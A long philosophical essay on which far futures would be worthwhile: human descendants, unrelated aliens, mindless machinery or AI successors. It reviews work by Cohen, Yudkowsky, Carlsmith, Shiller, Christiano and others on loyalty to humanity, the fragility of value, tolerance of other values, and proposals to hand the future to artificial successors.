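The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when we could replace it with something more valuable. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose we could build an even more magnificent pyramid, but only on the same spot, after demolishing the old one. If we cared only about how much value the world contains, we should demolish the old one. Cohen thinks we would have a reason not to, because we value this particular pyramid as well as its beauty. He calls this *particular valuing*.

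In *personal valuing*, a thing matters because of its relation to us. A family may keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had around it, or because a much-loved relative built it, even if nobody else would take it for free.

Cohen thinks we can value human beings both because they have a certain kind of value and because "they are us". He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, even envy, partly because such traits belong to the package we cherish.

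He accepts that a good enough replacement can outweigh this bias, though he thinks we should still mourn what we lost. Pugh and colleagues worry that the view may just express status quo bias, our habit of preferring things as they are because we are used to them.

Cohen's view is also harder to apply to the far future. The Great Pyramid can last for thousands of years, but the people living a million years from now will be new people whichever future we choose, so we could keep only a kind of being or a way of life. And if the strangers' civilisation already exists when we have to choose, particular valuing gives us the same reason to keep it as to keep ours, and only the thought that humans "are us" would favour humanity.

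### What a shared history can justify

In *Bio-Conservatism*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu try to explain why being "us" might matter. They borrow from Thomas Hurka's account of loyalty to nations, which holds that loyalty depends on a shared history that has produced something good. On this account, a man has no reason to favour a copy of his wife who has all her good qualities but none of their years together. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but it was evil, so it gives him no reason to favour them. Most members of a nation never meet, but together they may have created something good, such as a national health service.

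On this account, humans have a similar reason to favour one another. Only humans share the part of our history in which we developed the abilities that set us apart from other animals. That history has also produced science, art and a great deal of happiness.

Race is supposed to fail the test, because having the same skin colour isn't a valuable relationship. Loyalty among people who have resisted oppression together may seem to be a counterexample. But that loyalty seems defensible because they share a history that produced good things, so it depends on what they did together rather than on their colour.

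The resulting loyalty may be very weak. Williams had argued that if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, that alone is enough to make us do everything we can to rescue them. Savulescu replies that this claim is much less compelling if the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. We seem to have wanted to rescue them because we assumed they were *persons*, beings with abilities such as self-awareness and making their own choices.

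In their 2016 chapter, Pugh and colleagues imagine a building with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial in another. If you can save only one, they think you must save the extraterrestrial, because it is a person and the human is not. If both were persons, they think you could save the human out of loyalty to humanity, but only because the two would otherwise have equal claims to be saved.

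"Judging the Future from a Human Perspective" later allows that loyalty to humanity could be a stronger reason. Suppose we had to choose between saving humanity and saving an alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. According to the paper, one could plausibly hold that we may still save humanity, "at least up to a point". This is a better test of loyalty than Williams's invasion, because the aliens aren't attacking us.

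Where that point lies greatly affects which future we would have most reason to choose. The table gives a made-up example in which the human future is worth 100 and the strangers' future is worth at least as much.

| How strong our loyalty is | Theirs is worth 100 | Theirs is worth 150 | Theirs is worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only breaks ties | Ours | Theirs | Theirs |
| It makes our good count double | Ours | Ours | Theirs |
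| It outweighs any difference | Ours | Ours | Ours |

We could prefer a human future worth 100 to a non-human one worth 10,000 only if human good counted more than a hundred times as much as non-human good. Most people would forgive a man for saving his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but few would forgive him for letting a whole city drown to save his brother. Our ties to humans who will live a million years from now are also much weaker than his tie to his brother. So it is hard to see how loyalty could justify giving up an enormously better future.

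Loyalty may count for more when we are deciding whom to create, because nobody suffers if we never create a more excellent species, whereas someone who leaves the extraterrestrial in the fire lets a person die. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu accept that even a fairly weak loyalty could give us a reason not to create such a species. But anyone who thinks that adding good lives makes the world better can reply that the loss still counts, even if nobody exists to complain about it.

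Loyalty to humanity also doesn't require us to keep everything about humans as it is. Ageing takes away abilities we value, so longer lives would preserve more of what we care about, and becoming kinder might help us pursue our shared projects. Pugh and colleagues are unsure about their account. They note that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who both defend other kinds of partiality, doubt that partiality can extend to humanity as a whole. If those doubts are right, partiality to humanity may simply be speciesism.

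### Do we need people to come after us?

Scheffler is better known for arguing that we rely on future people more than we realise. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a full life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. He thinks many of us would lose enthusiasm for much of what we now do, even though our own lives would be no shorter.

Scheffler also thinks that part of valuing something is wanting it to last. Knutzen (2023) explains in *Unfinished Business* that, for Scheffler, we are attached to humanity as a form of life with its own culture and history, not merely as a biological species. Knutzen objects that this favours preserving our culture over developing it, so each generation might as well hope for a culture that never changes. If Knutzen is right, Scheffler's view doesn't help the first speaker, because the inhabitants of the repetitive future could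 preserve everything we love.

In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) argues that writers often exaggerate our need for posterity. One of them, Ernest Partridge, claims that without the idea of future generations our lives would be "confined, empty, bleak, pointless, and morally impoverished". Trisel answers that people marry, travel and finish degrees without any help from future generations. In his example, a girl has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain when her father learns that humanity will perish in two weeks. If he said there was now no point in helping her, the people around him would be disgusted and pull her out themselves. Relieving her pain is worthwhile however long humanity lasts.

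Scheffler and Trisel can both be right, because activities differ in how much they depend on posterity. Medical researchers who won't live to finish a vaccine need successors to complete it and patients to receive it, while the girl's rescuers need neither. But Scheffler's disaster comes within a month of our death. If it came a million years later, the researchers could expect to help as many people as they had hoped to. So even people whose work depends on posterity needn't be troubled by what happens to very remote generations.

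Trisel suspects that people who want humanity to last forever mainly want someone to appreciate them. He imagines future people who depend on our medicines but destroy our paintings and music and pretend that we never existed. He doubts that we would still want them to survive for as long as possible. He may be right about some ambitious novelists. But many parents want an ungrateful child to do well, and people who are loyal to humanity might feel the same way about ungrateful descendants.

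Knutzen thinks the projects humanity has already started give it another reason to continue. The goal of science, for example, is to understand nature, and he thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would stop us from getting any further. He compares such projects to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. He suggests that art is different because we can continue it but there is no finishing line to reach.

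A critic might say that progress has no value unless it makes somebody better off. Knutzen replies by comparing two futures in which people are equally well off. The future in which they find out how common intelligent life is in the universe seems more meaningful to him than the one in which they don't. He admits that he hasn't worked out how to weigh this kind of meaning against welfare.

He also accepts that if humanity finished all its important business, extinction would no longer be bad for this reason, though it might be bad for other reasons. He imagines a humanity that stops developing a million years from now. People still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and their lives are rich in meaning, but there is no further interesting and progressive change.

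That is very close to the repetitive future. The first speaker could borrow from Knutzen and say that one of our reasons for wanting humanity to continue will have expired by then. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that such a future isn't worthwhile, since the friendships will be as good as they ever were.

### Species, history or values

Whether we owe any loyalty to the descendant future depends on what we are loyal to. If it is our biological species, our loyalty wouldn't extend even to the first people who copied their minds into computers, because they would have no chromosomes and couldn't interbreed with anybody. They would be outsiders even if they remembered their weddings and still worried about their children. Few people whose parents had made the change would accept that their parents were outsiders.

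A shared history seems more promising. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu compare a changing humanity to a changing person. On one account of personal identity, a woman of eighty can be the same person as the six-year-old she no longer remembers being, as long as each stage of her life is closely connected to the next. In the same way, humanity could change completely without breaking its shared history. They conclude that loyalty gives us a reason to resist sudden and radical changes but not necessarily gradual ones. Since our descendants became galaxy-beings gradually, they could still have a claim on our loyalty.

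Gradual descent alone can't be enough, because small steps also connect chimpanzees to our distant ancestors. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu exclude chimpanzees by counting only the history in which we developed our distinctive abilities. But the galaxy-beings will have developed their own distinctive abilities long after anyone like us had gone, so they could exclude us by the same reasoning.

The steps might also lead somewhere terrible. Suppose each generation became slightly fonder of cruelty, until the galaxy-beings kept prisoners to torture for fun. Hurka's account sensibly implies that a history that produced such evil would give us little reason for loyalty. But it also means we can't know whether to be loyal to our descendants until we have judged what they do, and we need a standard for judging it.

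We might say instead that loyalty is based on shared values. The inhabitants of the unrelated future inherited nothing from us, but they might have come to love their friends and hate cruelty on their own. We would then have a reason to prefer them to descendants who had stopped doing either. But anyone with the same values would have as strong a claim, whatever their relation to us, so we would be applying a human standard rather than being loyal to humanity.

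Loyalty based on species or history doesn't extend to the unrelated future, but it gives us no reason to oppose that future unless something human is competing with it. A mother who saves for her daughter doesn't have to hope that the girl next door will fail. If humans have already died out and only the strangers or the mindless machinery can follow, we can prefer the strangers because their lives would be good, without being disloyal to anyone.

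## What a human standard says about futures unlike ours

If we prefer the strangers to the machinery because their lives would be good, we are applying a human standard to beings who have no tie to us. They meet that standard if their lives contain enough of what we care about. Yudkowsky doesn't object to them for being strangers, but he thinks they are very unlikely to meet it.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the "metamorals" by which we revise them. He imagines a critic, much like the second speaker, who finds this provincial and can easily picture a galactic civilisation whose members are nothing like us and find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky would welcome such a civilisation. He expects beings with pleasures he can't share and objectives he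 can't comprehend "if things go right". He and the critic disagree about what happens if nobody steers the future toward that outcome.

### The fragility argument

The essay leaves most of its reasoning to Yudkowsky's earlier posts, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When we hope for a strange and wonderful future, we are relying on values that humans have.
2. Most possible goal systems lack at least one important part of those values.
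3. Some parts are so important that a future without even one of them would be worth almost nothing.
4. Worthwhile things come about only when something that values them works to bring them about.
5. Therefore, a future whose makers inherited none of our values will probably be dull.

Premises 1 and 3 are about which standard of value we are using and what it implies. Premises 2 and 4 are predictions about what other minds will want and do. A person could share all of Yudkowsky's values and still think his predictions are wrong.

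Yudkowsky argues that people who want to leave the future unsteered have dropped only the values that look human, though they often believe they have set all their human values aside. He says they still hope for minds that feel something, enjoy it, do more than one thing and learn about the world. He suspects that they imagine interesting alien worlds and don't consider a universe full of paperclips.

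The wish that all minds should flourish in their own ways is generous, but it is our wish, and other minds needn't share it. A librarian might similarly buy books in languages she can't read because she wants every visitor to find something they love. The library has those books because of what she values, and if her successor cares only about keeping the shelves tidy, nobody will buy such books.

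A value realist can accept the comparison and add that the librarian is *right* to want this. The realist might reject premise 2, because any mind clever enough to fill a galaxy would discover what is really good. Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection, in which a superintelligence notices that its goals are worthless and rewrites them. But a mind that wants only paperclips will rewrite its goals only if that leads to more paperclips. It could learn every truth about value without acting on any of them. To rule this out, the realist must also claim that nobody can see that something is good without being moved to pursue it, but many people know they ought to visit their grandmother and don't go.

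### Losing one part of what we value

Yudkowsky supports premise 3 by describing three minds, each of which has almost all of our values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things. The last cares about everything except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

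The verdict on the last mind is the easiest to accept, at least for anyone who agrees with the later Moore. The replayed experience is much more extreme than the repetitive future, whose inhabitants have new conversations and fall in love with people they have never met. We could think a single experience on a loop is worth almost nothing and still think well of the repetitive future. So even if premise 3 is true, it does little to support the first speaker.

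All three cases also remove a component completely. That can ruin something that a slight reduction would not, as with the sound at a concert. Premise 3 doesn't cover a mind that has every component in slightly different proportions, such as one that cares a little less about novelty than we do and a little more about friendship.

### Which minds are likely to exist?

Premise 2 is about *possible* goal systems. Most books in a shop aren't gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are, because nobody writes books by drawing letters at random. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes a similar complaint about artificial minds. People who expect nothing good from them are often picturing a paperclip maximiser, or assuming that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to give it ours. The evidence that this picture influences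 people is weak, since it comes from a Twitter poll, but the complaint is fair because we need to know which minds are likely to arise.

In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would have a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of wanting a steady supply of novelty, and a low chance of having a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser, he lowered the chance of pleasure and pain to medium and the chance of wanting novelty to low. The unrelated future could contain either kind of being, and the conclusion that it will be dull is much better supported if it contains paperclip maximisers than if it contains evolved aliens.

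How much better depends partly on how many components are essential. If there are ten, and an unrelated species has an independent 50% chance of having each, its chance of having all ten is 1 in 1,024. If its chance of having each is 90%, its chance of having all ten is about 35%. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because animals that live in groups and raise helpless young may tend to acquire several of the components together.

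Premise 4 is what Yudkowsky means by "no free lunch". Novels, like paperclips, don't get made unless something values them. But the premise has at least one exception, because natural selection produced love and music without valuing either. Robin Hanson commented that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion. He asked whether it was terribly lucky that the universe produced values like ours, or whether such values would be rare only from now on.

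Yudkowsky replied that we consider evolution's path to human values fortunate because we judge it by human values. This explains why we feel lucky, as any species with its own values might. But it doesn't show how often evolution produces beings who love their friends, which is what we would need to know about the strangers.

A better answer Yudkowsky could give is that evolution left room for accidents, while a mind that has rearranged every galaxy within reach to suit a single goal leaves none. But then the argument also depends on the prediction that something will control the far future this thoroughly. If many kinds of beings share the future and none controls it, worthwhile things could again appear without anyone having planned them.

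### If small differences are fatal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply the fragility argument to one another. People don't all have the same values either, so perhaps we should expect other people's ideal futures to be nearly worthless too.

He thinks the best argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Two sisters, for example, might be looking for a house to share. Both want it to be warm and close to a park, and the elder also likes windows. If she picks her favourite of the twenty houses for sale, it will probably suit the younger sister too. But if she could have any physically possible building, and always wanted more windows, she might choose one with a million windows and no heating. Agreeing about ordinary choices gives people little protection when one of them searches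 every possibility for the one she rates highest.

Carlsmith points out that this argument applies however small the difference in values is. Some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or with one where everybody lived in a machine that gave them wonderful illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they got their way. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

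Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a route through a city before heading to opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But Alexander says that if they followed their theories far enough, utilitarians would conclude that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers that we should sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

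People might still disagree after careful reflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first artificial minds to be messy collections of makeshift parts, and expects their eventual goals to depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this also describes human minds fairly well.

We can extend the fragility argument to your own future self. If you read a book or fall in love next year, your values will change slightly. If slight differences are fatal, you can't trust your future self with the universe, and only your present self can make the future worthwhile. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky believes this, but anyone who accepts the argument has to say where it stops applying.

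One answer is that humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Even Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that the wishes people would have after reflection would not cohere.

A more promising answer is that people's wants have limits. If the elder sister wants no more windows once she has twenty, she will use the rest of her freedom to get a warm house near a park, and her younger sister needn't worry. But Carlsmith notes that this could be just as true of nonhuman minds. An octopus civilisation with a modest appetite for something pointless might use the rest of its resources for things we would admire.

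This raises a problem for Yudkowsky's conclusion. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, we should expect little from most human futures. If it takes large differences, we can expect something from nonhuman minds that partly share our values. For all unrelated minds to ruin the future and our descendants not to, the amount of difference that ruins it must be greater than that between us and our descendants, but no greater than that between us and any unrelated mind. This may be true, because humans share bodies, genes and upbringings that a paperclip maximiser lacks, but Yudkowsky would have to show it.

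Carlsmith thinks that many humans, as dictator of the universe, would create a future far better than paperclips, but that we shouldn't focus on what each agent would do with that power. Our neighbours' values have never exactly matched ours. Laws, incentives and limits on power help us live together while "not having to find out" what each of us would do with unlimited control. On this view, the danger comes at least as much from one agent having all the power as from that agent having the wrong values.

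Dividing power isn't enough to make a future good. Carlsmith asks how much we would like a lively ecosystem of staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers that fought and traded with one another. It might be better than a single maximiser, but by our standard, somebody in it still has to care about something worthwhile and be strong enough to protect it.

A reader of the essay also objected that if adding powerful beings who don't share our values always made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for us too, since every new person dilutes our share of power. The reader doubts that they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This refutes the claim that different values are always bad for us. But newcomers benefit us largely because they trade, invent things and keep the peace. The reader accepts that warlike newcomers, or ones who formed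 a coalition against humans, could be very bad for us.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

So far, we have judged futures by how much of what *we* like they contain. In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that this leaves out a large part of human ethics, namely how to treat those who like other things.

He imagines a group of humans who appeared in the 1960s and like paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They stack boxes of them neatly in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. Most of us would think this was their own business. We don't consider it a problem that one neighbour listens to noise music and another collects stamps when they could be enjoying something better.

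Carlsmith then supposes that the group grows. Its members work harder and cooperate better than anyone else, and they come to own most resources without cheating or threatening anybody. They will always respect other people's rights and leave everyone else room to pursue joy, love and understanding on a scale that is enormous by today's standards, but they will turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

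Carlsmith thinks that using an empty galaxy to make paperclips would be a "catastrophic waste of potential". He also thinks this is a very different kind of bad outcome from one in which the paperclip makers kill everyone and take their property. We may use force to defend ourselves against murderers, but we may only compete with people who want to use an empty galaxy for something we find pointless.

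The case shows why we shouldn't confuse a worthwhile future with the best one. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach and the paperclip makers take 99.9% of them. The remaining million galaxies could hold more love and discovery than Earth ever has. By a human standard, this future loses nearly all the value that was possible, but it could still be well worth bringing about.

Carlsmith imagines a man who wakes up among peaceful aliens who spend everything they have on paperclips, with no suffering and not much happiness. Carlsmith thinks the man should mostly leave them alone, even if he has the power to put their factories to better use. What the aliens want counts for something in itself, but it isn't all that matters, because we shouldn't help sadists get what they want, and Carlsmith rejects the theory that morality consists only of satisfying preferences.

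It's harder to say whether the aliens' getting what they want makes their *future* better. We might respect a neighbour's stamp collection because it is his, without thinking that the world needs more stamp collectors. If we respect what the aliens want in the same way, Carlsmith has given us reasons not to interfere with beings who already exist, but no reason to create them and little reason to think their civilisation is good. Someone who thinks it is good for anyone to get what they want will rate the aliens' future more highly.

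Carlsmith is also unusually open to respecting agents that have no experiences. He takes consciousness very seriously, but doubts that our concept of it is clear enough to carry so much moral weight. Aliens might decide that we lacked whatever they considered essential, because our introspection worked in the wrong way. His doubt is a good reason to be careful with anything that plans and has preferences. It is a weaker reason to respect the mindless future, because we have stipulated that nothing there experiences anything, and most people who accept that will find little left to respect.

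Carlsmith says that deciding what to tolerate probably requires values that are specifically human, or at least not universal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would see nothing wrong with taking its neighbour's garden. So we are still applying a human standard when we give a stranger a fair hearing.

### Telling two senseless futures apart

A future of our descendants and a future of unrelated alien AIs would both look senseless to us if we could see them. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* argues that, if things go well, we should still expect our descendants' future to be full of projects whose worth we can't see yet but would come to see, while we should expect a future of alien AIs to be "incomprehensible valueless nonsense".

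Under the essay's human standard, we don't have to take our descendants' word that their world is good. If you spent a million years growing wiser on your own and then visited the galaxy-beings, you might conclude that their world had gone badly wrong, and you wouldn't have to defer to them. The essay predicts that if you could develop along separate paths from who you are now, the resulting versions of you would eventually find one another silly. Similarly, a child could grow up to be a mathematician, an engineer or a composer, and in each case might think the other lives would have been much worse.

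The essay's optimism about the galaxy-beings may be compatible with its prediction that our own wiser selves would look down on them, though the two seem to conflict. A composer who is glad she didn't become an engineer rarely thinks that engineers' lives are worthless. She can see that bridges are useful and that building them is absorbing. Similarly, beings who took different paths from the same starting point could disagree about which life is best and still agree that most of those lives are worth living.

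We still need to know what justifies the optimism. The reason could be that the galaxy-beings descend from us, that they developed in a sound way, or that they started with our values.

The essay supports descent with a biological comparison. A living species usually has more in common with its own ancestors than with the other species that lived alongside those ancestors. That is often true, but it depends on which features we compare. Whales descend from four-legged land mammals. They still breathe air and feed their young on milk, as those ancestors did, but their shape is much more like a shark's. So descent may preserve some features without preserving the ones we care about.

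According to the essay, we want our own culture and laws to guide how the future develops partly just because they are ours, but mostly because they are more likely than the alternatives to get things right. This can't be true of every culture that changes carefully. Strangers who never adopt a new goal without centuries of open debate, but who started out indifferent to whether anything feels pain, may after a million years have an extremely well-considered indifference to pain. Debate can help them apply a standard of improvement, but they need to have the standard first, as with Yudkowsky's "flongier".

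The table compares four civilisations, all of which we would find equally baffling.

| Civilisation | Descends from us? | Started with values like ours? | Developed by careful steps? | Should we expect it to be worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The galaxy-beings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Descendants whose values a drug has scrambled | Yes | Yes | No | Not especially |
| Strangers who began by loving their friends and hating cruelty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
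| Strangers who began indifferent to pain | No | No | Yes | No |

The galaxy-beings and the friendly strangers differ only in descent, and we have about as much reason to expect good things of one as of the other. Optimism is justified by the values a civilisation starts with, combined with a way of developing that keeps what was good in them. Descent is useful mainly as evidence. We know what values our descendants will start with because they are ours, but we know nothing about the strangers' values until we meet them or learn how they arose. This gives us reason to expect more of the descendant future, but that reason would disappear if we found out that the strangers had begun much as we did.

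None of this guarantees that our descendants will turn out well, so the essay is right to add "if things go right." If Carlsmith is right that reflection can take people with similar values in very different directions, a million years of it could lead our descendants astray. But unlike the strangers indifferent to pain, they would at least start with some reason to correct their mistakes.

### Arguments for stepping aside

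Some philosophers think we should choose nonhuman successors over ourselves, not just tolerate them. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can create artificial beings who live much better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them.

He proposes that people have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation be much smaller than the last. No one would be killed, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do this, and he thinks people may have a right to keep having biological children. He claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

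Shiller's argument relies on a principle of future beneficence, on which we should make a modest sacrifice when it would make later generations far better off, even if different people will then exist. Many people already accept a negative version, on which we shouldn't enrich ourselves by leaving a ruined climate to people who will exist only because we did so. Shiller argues that it's hard to accept one principle without the other. Our choices affect which people will exist, so we rarely make any particular future person worse off than they would have been. Instead, we choose between higher and lower levels of well-being, and if it is wrong to choose the lower level for a small gain, we should be willing to make a small sacrifice for the higher one.

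Shiller also responds to people who would miss human life. If imperfections make our lives deeper, we can build them into artificial beings. He is willing to design beings who have gambling problems, or who look for love and mostly fail because of neurotic insecurities. He says it would be surprising if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. If we value diversity, artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and a small number of humans could remain.

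Shiller's standard is well-being, which he describes in familiar terms. The successors he imagines fall in love, feel exquisite joy, write novels about self-doubt and admire mathematical proofs. They are also loyal, wise and good-humoured. Almost all of these are human standards, and Shiller's complaint is that humans don't meet them very well. He asks us to give up our place in the future on the basis of a standard we can understand.

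His conclusion is therefore harder to dismiss, but it still depends on his assumption that we can build such beings. He concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created a mind. Suppose a human future is worth 100. An artificial one is worth 300 if its inhabitants are conscious and nothing if they aren't, because we would then have built the mindless future, in which nobody enjoys the novels. Replacement is better in expectation only if the chance that they are conscious is more than one in three.

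We may not have to choose between preserving humanity and replacing it with something better. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask whether we should let everyone die to replace humans with something that is "in all morally relevant respects, superior". They find it absolutely compelling that favouring a species merely for being that species is wrong, but they also want to preserve what is here. Their compromise is to keep the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and turn the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. Even if we kept the entire Milky Way and could reach only a million other galaxies, we would be giving up about a millionth of the total.

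But the compromise doesn't define what counts as superior. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that can do anything physically possible except moral reasoning, so humans have to tell it what to aim for. They deliberately leave that choice open. If we give the genie the wrong instructions, we are in the position of the younger sister, with everything beyond our galaxy in place of the million windows. The compromise protects existing life from our mistakes about value, but not the rest of the universe.

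In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives a more self-regarding defense of nonhuman successors. He argues that creating them could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This argument relies on the benefit reading of "from our perspective". It could persuade someone who cares only about what is good for humans, but it doesn't show that the successors' own lives would be worth living.

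### Successors we would trust

The AI researcher Paul Christiano relies on a standard of fair dealing. In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines, he considered when an AI would be a good successor even if it were "unaligned", meaning that it wasn't trying to do what its operators wanted. He noted that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Those people agree that handing the universe to a paperclip maximiser would be a problem, but don't think it is a realistic one.

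Christiano describes a deliberately implausible plan. We simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We then test whether its members are nice, meaning they would hand their own world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If they are, we show them the real world and give them control of it. Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and the plan applies it by doing for them what we would want others in our position to do for beings like us. It also matters that they would be careful about whom they handed their world to, because a civilisation that would hand it to anybody is no safer than whoever comes next.

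One commenter objected that if we would be glad to see these beings take over, we must expect their values to be fairly close to ours. They would be unaligned only in the sense that they don't take orders from us. This seems right, and it means Christiano hasn't found a successor who is good by some entirely different standard. Reciprocity is a human standard, even if other social species might also arrive at it.

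In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs to be conscious and, because they learn from human data, to share most of our social and moral concepts even if their preferences differ. He would therefore be happy to give them legal standing and some control of the future, as he would with human children. A future partly controlled by such AIs would still be related to us, because they would have learned much of how they think from us.

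An AI could share our concepts without sharing our values, however. A con artist has to understand trust and kindness better than most people do, and he uses that understanding to rob them. Barnett proposes giving the AIs only some control, and we could give them more as we saw how they used it, as we do with children. If they understood what we meant by cruelty and avoided it even when it would have benefited them, we would have much better grounds for leaving them a galaxy.
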